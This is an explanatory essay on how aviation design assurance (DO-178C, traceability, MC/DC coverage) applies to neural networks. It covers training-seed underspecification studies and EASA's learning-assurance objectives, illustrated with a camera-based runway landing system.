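# Design assurance for neural networks: what a design review can verify when the design contains learned weights

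## What a design review checks, and why it does not reach a network's function

Design assurance consists of the planned reviews, traces and checks that give engineers confidence, before a product enters service, that they have found and corrected the errors in its requirements, design and implementation. In a design review, people check design documents and artefacts against the requirements and a standard. The practice developed around things that somebody had drawn or written in full, such as a bracket, a circuit or a program. A reviewer could ask the design's author what any part of it was for.

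Engineers choose a neural network's general form, and an automatic procedure called training then sets the numbers that determine what it computes. In a network of useful size, nobody can read those numbers as instructions, as they could the code of an ordinary program. Reviewers can still examine the data, the form of the network, the training method, the finished numbers and the hardware that runs them. The easiest way to judge how much this reveals about the network's function is to compare it with a field that has a mature practice of software review, and civil aviation is the obvious choice.

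### The chain from requirement to code

Developers of airborne software mostly follow DO-178C, a guidance document that the American standards organisation RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, completed in 2011. According to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the first edition dates from 1982 and the current one gained official recognition in 2013.

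DO-178C treats a design as a chain of refinements. System requirements state what the equipment must do. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski describes high-level requirements as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundaries with the system. Engineers then make architectural decisions (which modules exist and what passes between them) and refine the requirements into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. A compiler turns that source code into the executable that runs on the aircraft.

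Suppose an aircraft needs a warning for a low approach with the landing gear up. The chain might look like this.

| Step | In the example | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The aircraft warns the crew when it is low and the gear is up | Engineers settle this outside DO-178C, in a separate system and safety process |
| High-level requirement | The software sets the warning when height is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down | Agreement with the system requirement, accuracy, consistency, a way to verify it |
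| Architecture | One module reads the sensors, another decides, a third drives the warning | Fit with the high-level requirements, and isolation of parts that must not disturb each other |
| Low-level requirement | The decision function returns "true" if height is less than 500 and the lock signal is "false" | Agreement with the high-level requirement, correct algorithms |
| Source code | One line that compares the height with 500 and tests the lock signal | Agreement with the low-level requirement and the architecture |

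The standard has seven objectives for high-level requirements alone. The requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, be verifiable, conform to the project's standards, and trace to the system requirements, and the algorithms must be accurate. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes how developers worked through these objectives for their own product.

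Holloway and Graydon reconstructed DO-178C's implicit argument for why these checks make an aircraft safe. If the high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements, and the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements, then the software is correct. Concluding that correct software is also safe requires assuming that the system requirements already contain everything needed for safety. Without that assumption, following the guidance may well produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. Holloway and Graydon also found that the standard rarely includes an explanation of why a given set of objectives is enough. The committee behind it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. This lack of explanation is tolerable while software stays much the same, but becomes awkward when a new technology makes an objective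 impossible to meet and engineers have to decide what would serve the same purpose.

### Traceability, coverage and assurance levels

Traceability means documented links along the chain, in both directions. Every requirement links to the code that meets it and the tests that check it, so a reviewer can find required functions that nobody built. Every piece of code also links back to a requirement that justifies it, so the reviewer can find functions that nobody asked for. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) defines a set of requirements as complete when upstream intent explains every downstream artefact and downstream evidence answers every upstream intent. In the gear warning, a reviewer can trace the number 500 in the code back to the sentence it came from.

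Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests have exercised. Statement coverage requires that the tests run every statement. Decision coverage requires that every decision come out both true and false. The strictest grade, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition inside a decision affects the outcome on its own. The gear warning has two conditions, and three tests suffice: low with the gear unlocked (warning), high with the gear unlocked (no warning), and low with the gear locked (no warning). MC/DC is simple enough that *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst) gives assessors a five-step method for evaluating a developer's claims without a coverage tool.

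Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, and other checks are needed to show that the code is correct. Suppose the programmer typed 50 where the requirement has 500, and the testers used heights of 20 and 1,000 feet. All three tests would pass and MC/DC would be complete. A test near the boundary would find the error, and so would a reviewer who compared the line of code with its requirement.

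Assurance levels determine how much of this work a piece of software needs. The separate safety process assigns a level from A to E according to the worst effect of a malfunction. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, reproduce the aviation scale: a catastrophic failure requires level A and a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, a hazardous one level B and one in ten million, and a major one level C and one in a hundred thousand. Level E has no objectives. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists the coverage required at each level: MC/DC at A, decision coverage at B, statement coverage at C, and none at D. Review requirements also increase with the level. Objectives for low-level requirements begin at level C, and at level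 B someone other than the author has to carry out many of the checks.

### What a neural network consists of

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function called the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), r(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. For an image, the first inputs are pixel values and the last output might be a score for "runway".

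The layers, connections and activation functions make up the architecture, which engineers fix before training. The weights, which usually include the added constants, start at arbitrary values. Engineers then train the network on examples with known answers, called labels. A loss function turns the difference between the network's outputs and the labels into a single number, which is larger when the outputs are worse. An algorithm called the optimiser works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that would lower it, and repeats until a stopping rule ends the run.

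A reviewer therefore has five different things to examine:

- the data, including the labels and the choice of which examples to collect;
- the architecture;
- the training procedure, meaning the loss function, optimiser, settings, starting values and stopping rule that act on the data;
- the trained weights;
- the implementation, meaning the converted network as it runs on the target hardware.

Each of these can be documented. Durand and colleagues, who worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing and at Stanford, want developers to record the data and how it was split, the architecture, the weights before and after training, the random seeds, the software and hardware versions, and the training logs. A second team should then be able to reproduce the experiment. But a team can reproduce a network without knowing what it does, as a very small example shows.

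### One design, two functions

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = a·r(x₁ + x₂) + b·r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

To keep the arithmetic short, the numbers inside the brackets are fixed, and training sets only the weights a and b. The inputs are 0 or 1. With (a, b) = (1, −2), the network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. With (a, b) = (0, 1), it computes AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

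| x₁ | x₂ | r(x₁ + x₂) | r(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | y with (1, −2) | y with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 |

The architecture is the same in both cases, and the source code is identical because it reads a and b from a file. Any set of tests also gives the same coverage in both cases. Even if the programmer writes r as a branch ("if z is greater than 0, return z, otherwise return 0"), the branch depends only on x₁ and x₂, and a and b are used only afterwards. A reviewer who has only the code, the architecture and the coverage report cannot tell whether the product computes XOR or AND.

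The coverage report is also misleading because tests can achieve full coverage without detecting that a network fails to compute XOR. Two tests, (0, 0) and (1, 1), send both branches both ways. This gives full decision coverage and, since each decision has a single condition, full MC/DC, the highest grade of coverage. XOR is 0 for both inputs, so a network with a = b = 0, which outputs 0 for every input, passes both tests. A tester could catch the error by testing every row of the truth table, but only because the table has four rows.

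In this example, the labels alone determine which of the two functions training produces. Both runs use the same inputs, loss function and optimiser, and both start at (a, b) = (0, 0). The loss is the sum of squared errors over the four rows. With XOR's labels it is 2(a − 1)² + (2a + b)², which is zero only at (1, −2). With AND's labels it is 2a² + (2a + b − 1)², which is zero only at (0, 1). Each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient of the loss from the weights. After a hundred steps, each run is within a hundredth of the weights that make its loss zero.

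The labels tell a reviewer which function the developers wanted, but not which function the trained network computes. The first step of the XOR run leads to (0.4, 0), where the four outputs are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. If the surrounding software rounds these to the nearest whole number, the result is 0, 0, 0, 1. A network trained on correct XOR labels but stopped at this step therefore computes AND. A reviewer could spot the problem in the training log, where the loss has fallen only from 2 to 1.36, but not in the data.

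Implementation can change the function again. If the target hardware stores only weights between −1 and 1 and clips others to that range, the correct pair (1, −2) becomes (1, −1). The last row then gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the network computes OR instead of XOR. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list this kind of divergence among the standing concerns in aviation, because developers train networks on powerful machines and deploy them on constrained ones.

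The remaining item to review is the weights. For this network, reviewing them is enough to determine its function exactly, because anyone who has the pair (1, −2) and the formula can fill in the table in a minute.

### From two weights to millions

Checking every row of the table worked because there were only four inputs. Even a small greyscale image, 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, has about 10 to the power 24,000 possible values, which is far too many to check one by one.

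Reasoning about the formula can avoid trying every input, but it gets harder as the network grows. Wherever the same set of neurons is switched on, a ReLU network is an ordinary linear formula. The small network above has three such regimes (both neurons off, the first on, both on), but the number of conceivable on-off patterns doubles with each added neuron, and 240 neurons allow about 10 to the power 72. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) studied a network that suggested manoeuvres to a car on a motorway from 84 input values. They translated versions of different sizes into systems of constraints and used a solver to find the largest leftward speed each could suggest when another vehicle was on the left. The solver took 5.4 seconds for the smallest network, labelled 4×10, and nearly four hours for the 4×50 network. For the 4×60 network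 it ran out of time before finding the maximum, although it could prove in about three hours that the speed would not exceed 3 metres per second. The maximum speeds it found for the other networks ranged from 0.47 to 2.11. All the networks were trained on the same data, but not all of them met the safety property.

Those networks were tiny, and in 2023 Durand and colleagues still judged such formal verifiers too slow for the models aerospace companies want to use, which often have millions of parameters. They write that it is impossible to trace the impact of a single parameter on the output. This is slightly too strong, because a computer can work out exactly what a small change in one weight does to the output for a given image. But it cannot supply a short statement of what that weight is for that holds across all images, like the one for the 500 in the gear warning.

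A reviewer also cannot compare the weights with a list of correct values, because different weights can produce the same outputs. Doubling the numbers inside the first bracket of the XOR network and halving a leaves every output unchanged, and so does swapping the two neurons. Large networks allow an enormous number of such changes. DO-178C has an objective that a "parameter data item file", which holds numbers kept outside the code, be correct and complete, and on paper a file of weights could qualify. But an engineer who enters a threshold in such a file has a requirement to check it against, and no such requirement exists for an individual weight.

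The sources appear to disagree about code coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Cheng and colleagues say this is true only for smooth activation functions. With ReLU, they argue, every neuron contains a branch, and MC/DC becomes intractable because the branching possibilities grow exponentially. Much depends on what is counted. MC/DC concerns each decision separately and does not require testing every combination of branches, which is the number that grows exponentially. A typical implementation also applies the same few lines of code to every neuron in one short loop, which a test or two will cover. However it is counted, code coverage does not show whether the weights are right. Researchers have since devised separate measures that apply to the neurons rather than the code.

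### How the aviation committee states the problem

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have run a joint committee on machine learning in aviation since 2019, under the names G-34 and WG-114. Its first product was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), numbered AIR6988 and ER-022, which SAE International describes as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for such systems. The committee summarised the gap for an FAA meeting in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In the established approach, people design software for other people to read and audit, and source code traces to functional requirements. With machine learning, a model's complex design "is not directly understandable by humans", and the low-level design "developed by the machine" is not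 directly traceable to functional needs.

Engineers building a neural network still write system requirements, choose an architecture, and write the code that multiplies and adds. The chain no longer includes low-level requirements, in which a person once explained each piece of the design. Training sets the weights from examples without producing that explanation.

The word "directly" leaves room for indirect routes, but opinions differ on which to take. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, a talk by members of the committee, held that trust in a model requires "opening the box" to a degree that suits its intended use. Durand and colleagues argue against opening it, because architectures change too fast for regulators to certify one by one and restricting developers to interpretable models would reduce performance. They would base certification on how the whole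 system performs. They also observe that tracing a parameter to a requirement would mean tracing the training data to the requirement, since the data produced the parameter. That point is sound but limited, since the XOR run that stopped early had perfectly traceable data. Data traceability documents what the developers wanted the network to learn, but someone must still establish what it learned. The European regulator calls the planned work of doing so learning assurance.

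None of this is settled practice. The committee's standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists its publication for the end of 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

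### Tasks without a complete specification

XOR was also an easy case because its specification is complete. Four rows define the intended output for every possible input. With a specification like that, enough computation may overcome the problem of an unreadable design. Many of the tasks for which engineers want neural networks have no such specification. Gabreau and colleagues give pedestrian detection as their example of a problem that is difficult to specify, and recognising a runway is another.

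The first requirement is easy to write: the software shall report a runway when the camera image contains one. Refining it is harder. An engineer must decide whether a runway counts if it is covered by snow, has worn markings or is half hidden by cloud, and what distinguishes it from the taxiway alongside. The engineer can answer these questions in ordinary words, but no one has turned the answers into rules about pixel values that classify every image correctly. With such rules, a programmer could write the code directly, without training a network.

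The labelled images supply what is missing from the specification, so Cheng and colleagues treat the data as an implicit part of it and call for the data to be validated as a requirement would be. Engineers still need some statement of the task that is independent of the data before they can call the data inadequate. If the images were the whole specification, nobody could fault a collection for having no snow-covered runways, because the specification would contain nothing about snow.

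They can usually state a set of operating conditions and a tolerable rate of failure. In an illustrative hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues class a missed runway as a major failure, level C, and allow it a probability of one in ten thousand per approach. This is a proper requirement, and testers can check it. About 30,000 independent, representative approaches without a miss would support it at 95% confidence. But it does not specify which approaches may fail, and it cannot be broken down into requirements for individual layers or weights. Two networks could both meet it while one failed mostly in snow and the other mostly at dusk, and a reviewer could not tell from the requirement which network was intended.

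## Retraining experiments: one approved design, many different networks

Many different networks can meet the same tolerable failure rate, and researchers can produce some of them by rerunning the same training program. The program randomly chooses the starting weights and the order of the examples, using a random-number generator that the engineer starts with a number called the seed. A new seed produces different trained weights, even though the data, architecture, loss function and settings stay as the reviewers approved them. Several groups have measured how much the network's behaviour changes as a result.

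### Similar test scores, different behaviour

The best-known measurements come from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, and 30 copies of BiT (Big Transfer), a larger network that developers first train on a much bigger collection of images. Within each group, the copies differed only in the seed. The ordinary test used photographs from ImageNet, the public collection that also supplied the training images. The researchers then ran stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions, using degraded versions of the ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and places.

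| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The drops in mean score reflect a weakness that all the copies share, so a reviewer could discover it by testing any one of them. The standard deviations measure how much the scores depend on the seed. The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than ten times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. If these scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about ten percentage points apart. On ObjectNet, the scores varied hardly more than on the ordinary test, so changed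 conditions do not always expose differences between copies.

The medical studies were smaller. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They trained another ten to identify skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types. They report the spread in scores through charts and significance tests, without a table of the scores themselves. In both studies, some networks that did well on the ordinary test did poorly on a stress test.

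A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found a much larger spread on a language task. They took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained 100 copies of it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same BERT weights, and the seed affected only the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions, so they would have looked nearly interchangeable even in an answer-by-answer comparison.

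The stress test contained pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these swapped pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, while guessing would score 50%. A copy that scores zero accepts every swapped sentence, as a network would if it had learned to accept any second sentence that uses the same words as the first. That shortcut often gives the right answer in ordinary data.

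### Why the seed makes a difference

The two-weight network from the XOR example shows the mechanism. Suppose the engineers collected no data with both inputs equal to 1, so the training set has only three of the four rows. The second neuron, r(x₁ + x₂ − 1), outputs 0 on all three. The weight b therefore has no effect on any training output, and the loss is 2(a − 1)². Training moves a to 1 and leaves b at its initial value. If the seed started b at −2, the finished network computes XOR. If it started b at −1, the weights are (1, −1), the same pair that clipping produced, and the network computes OR. Both networks have zero training loss and score 100% on any test that also lacks the fourth row.

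D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. In a later abstract of the paper, they define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a model, and call it underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. The term applies to the pipeline, so a project can have this problem even when its requirements are complete. "Compute XOR" is a complete requirement, but the three rows of data and a test of the same kind do not ensure that a trained network meets it. The underlying idea dates back to at least 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman wrote about the "Rashomon effect", in which many models fit the same data equally well, according to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026).

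In a large network, the alternatives can be far apart. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, meaning settings of the weights that no small change can improve, and that training is about equally likely to end in any of several. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later study of their 100 networks, fits this account. It found that the networks that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The starting weights and the order of the examples influence which basin a run ends in.

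The hardware can influence it too. Computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit in standard double-precision arithmetic. A graphics processor adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that may change from run to run. Differences this small can matter because each of the many thousands of training steps starts from the result of the one before. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing one bit of the starting weights can lead to as much disagreement between two finished networks as changing the seed, though this depended on how long training lasted.

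### Limits, and evidence from newer models

Jordan found that retrained networks were about equally good on new photographs like those they were trained on, even though their test scores varied. He trained a network 60,000 times on small photographs and split the test set in half. After long training, the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half did only 0.02% better than average on the second. Nearly all the variation in ordinary test scores came from which photographs happened to be in the test. The two exceptions he names are unstable training and a difference between the training and test conditions. Stress tests fall under the second.

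The networks were equally accurate but failed on different images. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of them classified one photograph correctly. These differences matter little for estimating a failure rate, but an investigator who wants to know whether the network in a crashed vehicle would have recognised a particular obstacle has to test that network.

Language models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was largely stable, apart from two outlying runs at the largest size, both of which had sudden spikes in the loss during training. Runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, with Cohen's kappa values of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For four-option questions with evenly spread answers, that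 means two runs choose the same option about five times in eight.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for differences between models that appear only after the models are adapted to a new task. They trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, varying only the seed. They then trained each model further to work out angles between lines joining cities. Each second-stage example used cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the stress test mixed the two groups. All the models had finished the first stage with losses within a 5% band, but their best accuracy on mixed cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Choosing the models with the lowest first-stage loss would not have helped, because the best 27 by that measure included only two of the 15 that later generalised well.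 Good results depended on the combination of starting weights and data order rather than on either alone.

Yang and Park chose an artificial task because they could know its correct geometry, so the size of the spread is weak evidence about commercial products. But many developers buy a pretrained model and adapt it. If the effect carries over, they inherit the result of a random draw made at another company, and neither the supplier's loss figures nor their own ordinary test will reveal it.

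There is little evidence about larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a first stage of training on artificial data improves language models. For one setup with three billion parameters, the researchers used three seeds for each approach. The effect on every category of downstream task kept the same direction across the seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Three seeds are enough to show that a main result is fairly steady, but too few to find an unusual network that turns up once in 50 runs. The researchers ran most other setups only once because of the cost, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) says comparisons across seeds are rare for large models for the same reason.

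### What an approval can cover

Approving a training recipe therefore does not mean approving every network it produces. D'Amour and colleagues similarly conclude that published stress-test results describe the one saved set of weights that was tested and may not hold for the architecture in general. The European regulator, EASA, includes initialisation among the items for review, but a reviewer who approves drawing the starting weights from a given distribution has accepted any starting weights that distribution can produce.

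Evidence about behaviour has to be tied to one frozen set of weights. Engineers can save the final weights file, compute a checksum (a short code that changes if anything in the file changes) and record it in every test report. If they train again, even with the same recipe, they get a new file and have to repeat the behavioural tests. Converting the weights for the target hardware also produces a new file, which needs its own evidence.

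Some evidence carries over to a retrained network. The labels are as accurate as before, and the review of the training code still applies. Jordan's results suggest that average accuracy under the training conditions will also be about the same, as long as training is stable. But the team cannot assume that the network will behave the same way in unusual conditions.

A team could try to approve the recipe statistically by training many networks and testing them all. If 50 out of 50 pass, the team can be 95% confident that the recipe produces a failing network less than about 6% of the time. Getting that figure below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 networks without a failure. Testing the one network that will go into the product takes much less work, and even schemes that approve the retraining of medical devices in advance include a plan for evaluating the new versions. Variation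 between seeds also raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another, as *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows for medical imaging, because a new seed for the old model might have produced the same improvement.

### Possible remedies

Engineers can respond by adding stress tests to the requirements. In the small network, requiring the correct output for the fourth row rules out the OR network. Engineers can also train several networks and keep the one that does best, because the differences between networks under changed conditions can be real. They should confirm the choice on stress data they did not use to make it.

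However, somebody has to think of the right stress test first. McCoy and colleagues tested six categories of sentence pairs, and their networks were reasonably consistent on five of them. A team that had required only those five could have approved a network that failed almost completely on the sixth. Retrained networks can help find such tests, because wherever two of them give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* formalizes this idea by defining the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidates. Comparing two candidates cannot reveal mistakes that both make.

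Averaging the outputs of several networks reduces the effect of any single seed and can warn of disagreement. If an XOR network and an OR network both receive the missing row, their average output of 0.5 shows that they disagree, but not which is right. Averaging doesn't correct shared errors, and all 100 of McCoy's networks gave the wrong answer to the same 526 questions in the ordinary test (some of those questions probably had incorrect labels). It can also dilute a rare success. In Yang and Park's experiment, 216 of the 278 models were in the lowest group, so a random selection of ten would typically contain about eight of them. The average is itself a larger network with its own frozen weights, and it takes several times as much computation to run. Averaging the *scores* of several networks, by contrast, gives the buyer information about the recipe but little about the network in the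 product.

Constraints in the architecture address the cause more directly, because they stop training from reaching some of the wrong functions. If the code of the small network forces b to equal −2a, training on the three rows produces XOR from any starting point. But the engineer who wrote that constraint already knew what the fourth row should be. Such knowledge sometimes exists in medicine. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, uses clinicians' experience to correct an underspecified model. It also discusses methods that restrict how a model responds to its inputs, for instance by preventing a prediction from falling when a certain measurement rises. Nobody has a comparable rule that covers the whole task of recognising a runway in an image.

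A constraint also has to be correct. Yang and Park gave some of their models the true coordinates of every city throughout training, and mean accuracy on the mixed cities rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they gave shuffled coordinates instead, the models still learned the ordinary task, but accuracy on the mixed cities stayed at 0.17.

The last remedy is to fix the seed, which is meant to make training reproducible. If a second team follows the documented recipe and gets an identical file, the reviewers know that the product's weights came from the data and code they examined, and that nobody altered the file or left a step out of the records. Recording the seed is not enough, because the software and hardware must also carry out the arithmetic in the same order. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers repeated the training of a language model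 twice from its original seed. The resulting models resembled the original, and each other, only slightly more than models from different seeds did. Where exact reproduction is impossible, a team can still keep and test the original file, but it can't use retraining to check where the file came from.

Reproducibility does not make the network correct. If the fixed seed starts b at −1, training on the three rows will produce the OR network every time. Nor can any seed be relied on to give good results. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks and found no evidence that any of them was consistently better, including 42, a popular choice with a reputation for being lucky. A seed that worked well is also little help once the recipe changes, because adding a few photographs to the training data changes every later step of the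 calculation.

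## EASA's learning assurance, applied to a landing camera

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight-control software, to develop its method for reviewing neural networks. Their first study ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and examined a camera system that guides aircraft to a runway. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and examined one that detects other aircraft. It dealt mainly with hardware, explanations of a network's output and the safety assessment. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both studies.

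EASA concluded that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning. In the wording Aviation Today (2021) quoted, the main challenge is to guarantee that training on a sample of data leads to adequate performance on operational data the network has never seen, which engineers call generalisation. Most of the method is meant to make generalisation more likely or to measure it.

### The W-shaped process

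Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. They refine the requirements down the left side, build the product at the bottom and verify it up the right side. The first study adapted this diagram into a W.

Requirements still come first. Engineers then collect, label and divide the data (data management), and choose the architecture, the training procedure and the acceptable results (learning process management). They train several candidates, select one and test it, which completes the first V. In the second V they convert the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft, and verify it again. An independent check of the data and the learning follows, and the process ends with the usual verification of the requirements.

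EASA turned these steps into numbered objectives in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). The prefix DA marks objectives on planning and requirements, DM those on data, LM those on learning and IMP those on implementation. An objective constrains a network's function only if meeting it rules out some functions the network might otherwise compute. Two networks as different as the XOR and AND examples could both meet many of the objectives.

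### The landing system and its requirements

Issue 02 includes Daedalean's visual landing system as a worked example. The system is for light aircraft landing by day in good visibility, and its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. The pilot makes all the decisions. On the final descent, the system shows the pilot how far the aircraft is above, below or to the side of the intended path, much as a radio-based instrument landing system does.

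The neural network finds the runway in the image and works out the runway's geometry from a cropped part of the image. Conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from that geometry, smooths successive estimates, monitors the sensors and decides whether to display the guidance. This division helps a reviewer a great deal, because the position calculation is explicit geometry that can be checked line by line. The reviewer can also work out how far a corner misplaced by a few pixels would shift the estimated position. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a report for the FAA, includes a sensitivity analysis of this kind.

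The requirements include the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the network has to work. For the landing system, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, and adds brightness and contrast for the camera. Objective DA-03 requires developers to define these parameters, and under DA-07 experts review their ranges and dependencies. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), developers receive no further guidance on how to define an ODD, and the paper proposes its own method.

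An ODD defines the conditions for which the developers must have evidence, but it does not determine what the network computes under those conditions. It also gives the surrounding software a basis for switching the guidance off. The landing system disables its output when it detects an unfamiliar kind of image or estimates that its uncertainty is high.

EASA also partly addresses the break in traceability. Some development choices, such as the architecture or the training settings, may not follow from any higher requirement. EASA calls these derived requirements, and DA-08 and DA-09 require the developer to validate them and pass them to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment. The developer can therefore treat a loss function like an unexplained design decision in conventional software, but can't do this for individual weights because no one chose them.

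The public example is weakest at this first step. EASA acknowledges that the two reports behind it did not explicitly state complete requirements for the system, its data or its pre-processing, although a real assessment would depend on them. Readers can therefore see how Daedalean examined its network, but not everything the network had to do.

### Reviewing the images

People marked the four corners of the runway in every image. Several people worked independently on labeling and validation. Reviewers inspected samples of the labels using ISO 2859-1, a standard for checking batches by sampling.

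Under Objective DM-06, the developers then divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare candidate networks and settings, and they reserve the test set for measuring the network they finally choose. At Daedalean, a separate group created the test set and nobody labelled it until the test phase, so the developers could not tune the network to its correct answers. Daedalean also took account of runways and landings when dividing the images, so that the test set would not consist only of runways used in training.

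DM-07 covers the quality of the data under five headings: completeness, representativeness, accuracy, traceability and independence.

To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing each ODD parameter into intervals, which splits the ODD into boxes, and counting the images in each box. The landing system has eight parameters. With five intervals each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 boxes, and many of them will be empty. A later objective, LM-16, is less demanding and requires a performance evaluation that covers all pairs of parameters. Eight parameters form 28 pairs with 25 combinations of intervals each, or 700 combinations in total. A few dozen well-chosen images could include all of them, but could still miss a problem that arises only when three conditions occur together, such as evening light, haze and a long distance to the runway.

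A full box may also be less informative than it looks, because its images could all show the same runway. None of the eight parameters describes the surroundings, and EASA concedes that nobody can list every possible image background.

A European research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked for better methods. According to EASA's Issue 02, it concluded that developers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement. One method it examined, principal component analysis, reduces each image to two or three numbers that capture as much of the variation as possible and plots them. Clusters and gaps in the plot may indicate conditions with too many or too few images. Another method compares two data sets sample by sample, and a third uses entropy, a measure of how varied or complex the content is, to find regions that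 may need more examples.

These methods can show an expert where to look, but someone still has to interpret the results. A gap in the plot may be a missing condition or a combination that never occurs. Reducing each data point to two or three numbers can also hide a real gap. Comparing the test set with the training set will not reveal a condition that both lack.

A representative data set contains each condition about as often as aircraft will meet it in service. For simple quantities such as altitude or brightness, statistical tests can compare the images with the expected distribution, if that distribution is known. For whole images, the first study proposed a discriminator, a separate program that estimates whether a data set comes from the intended conditions. Developers check that it accepts data from inside those conditions and rejects data from outside. This check needs no labels,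 but developers must come up with suitable outside examples.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one landing in a thousand happens in haze at dusk, a representative set of 38,000 independent images will contain about 38 such images, which is too few to establish how well the network performs in those conditions. Adding thousands more would improve the estimate but make the set unrepresentative. Developers can keep separate test sets, or weight the results by how common each condition is.

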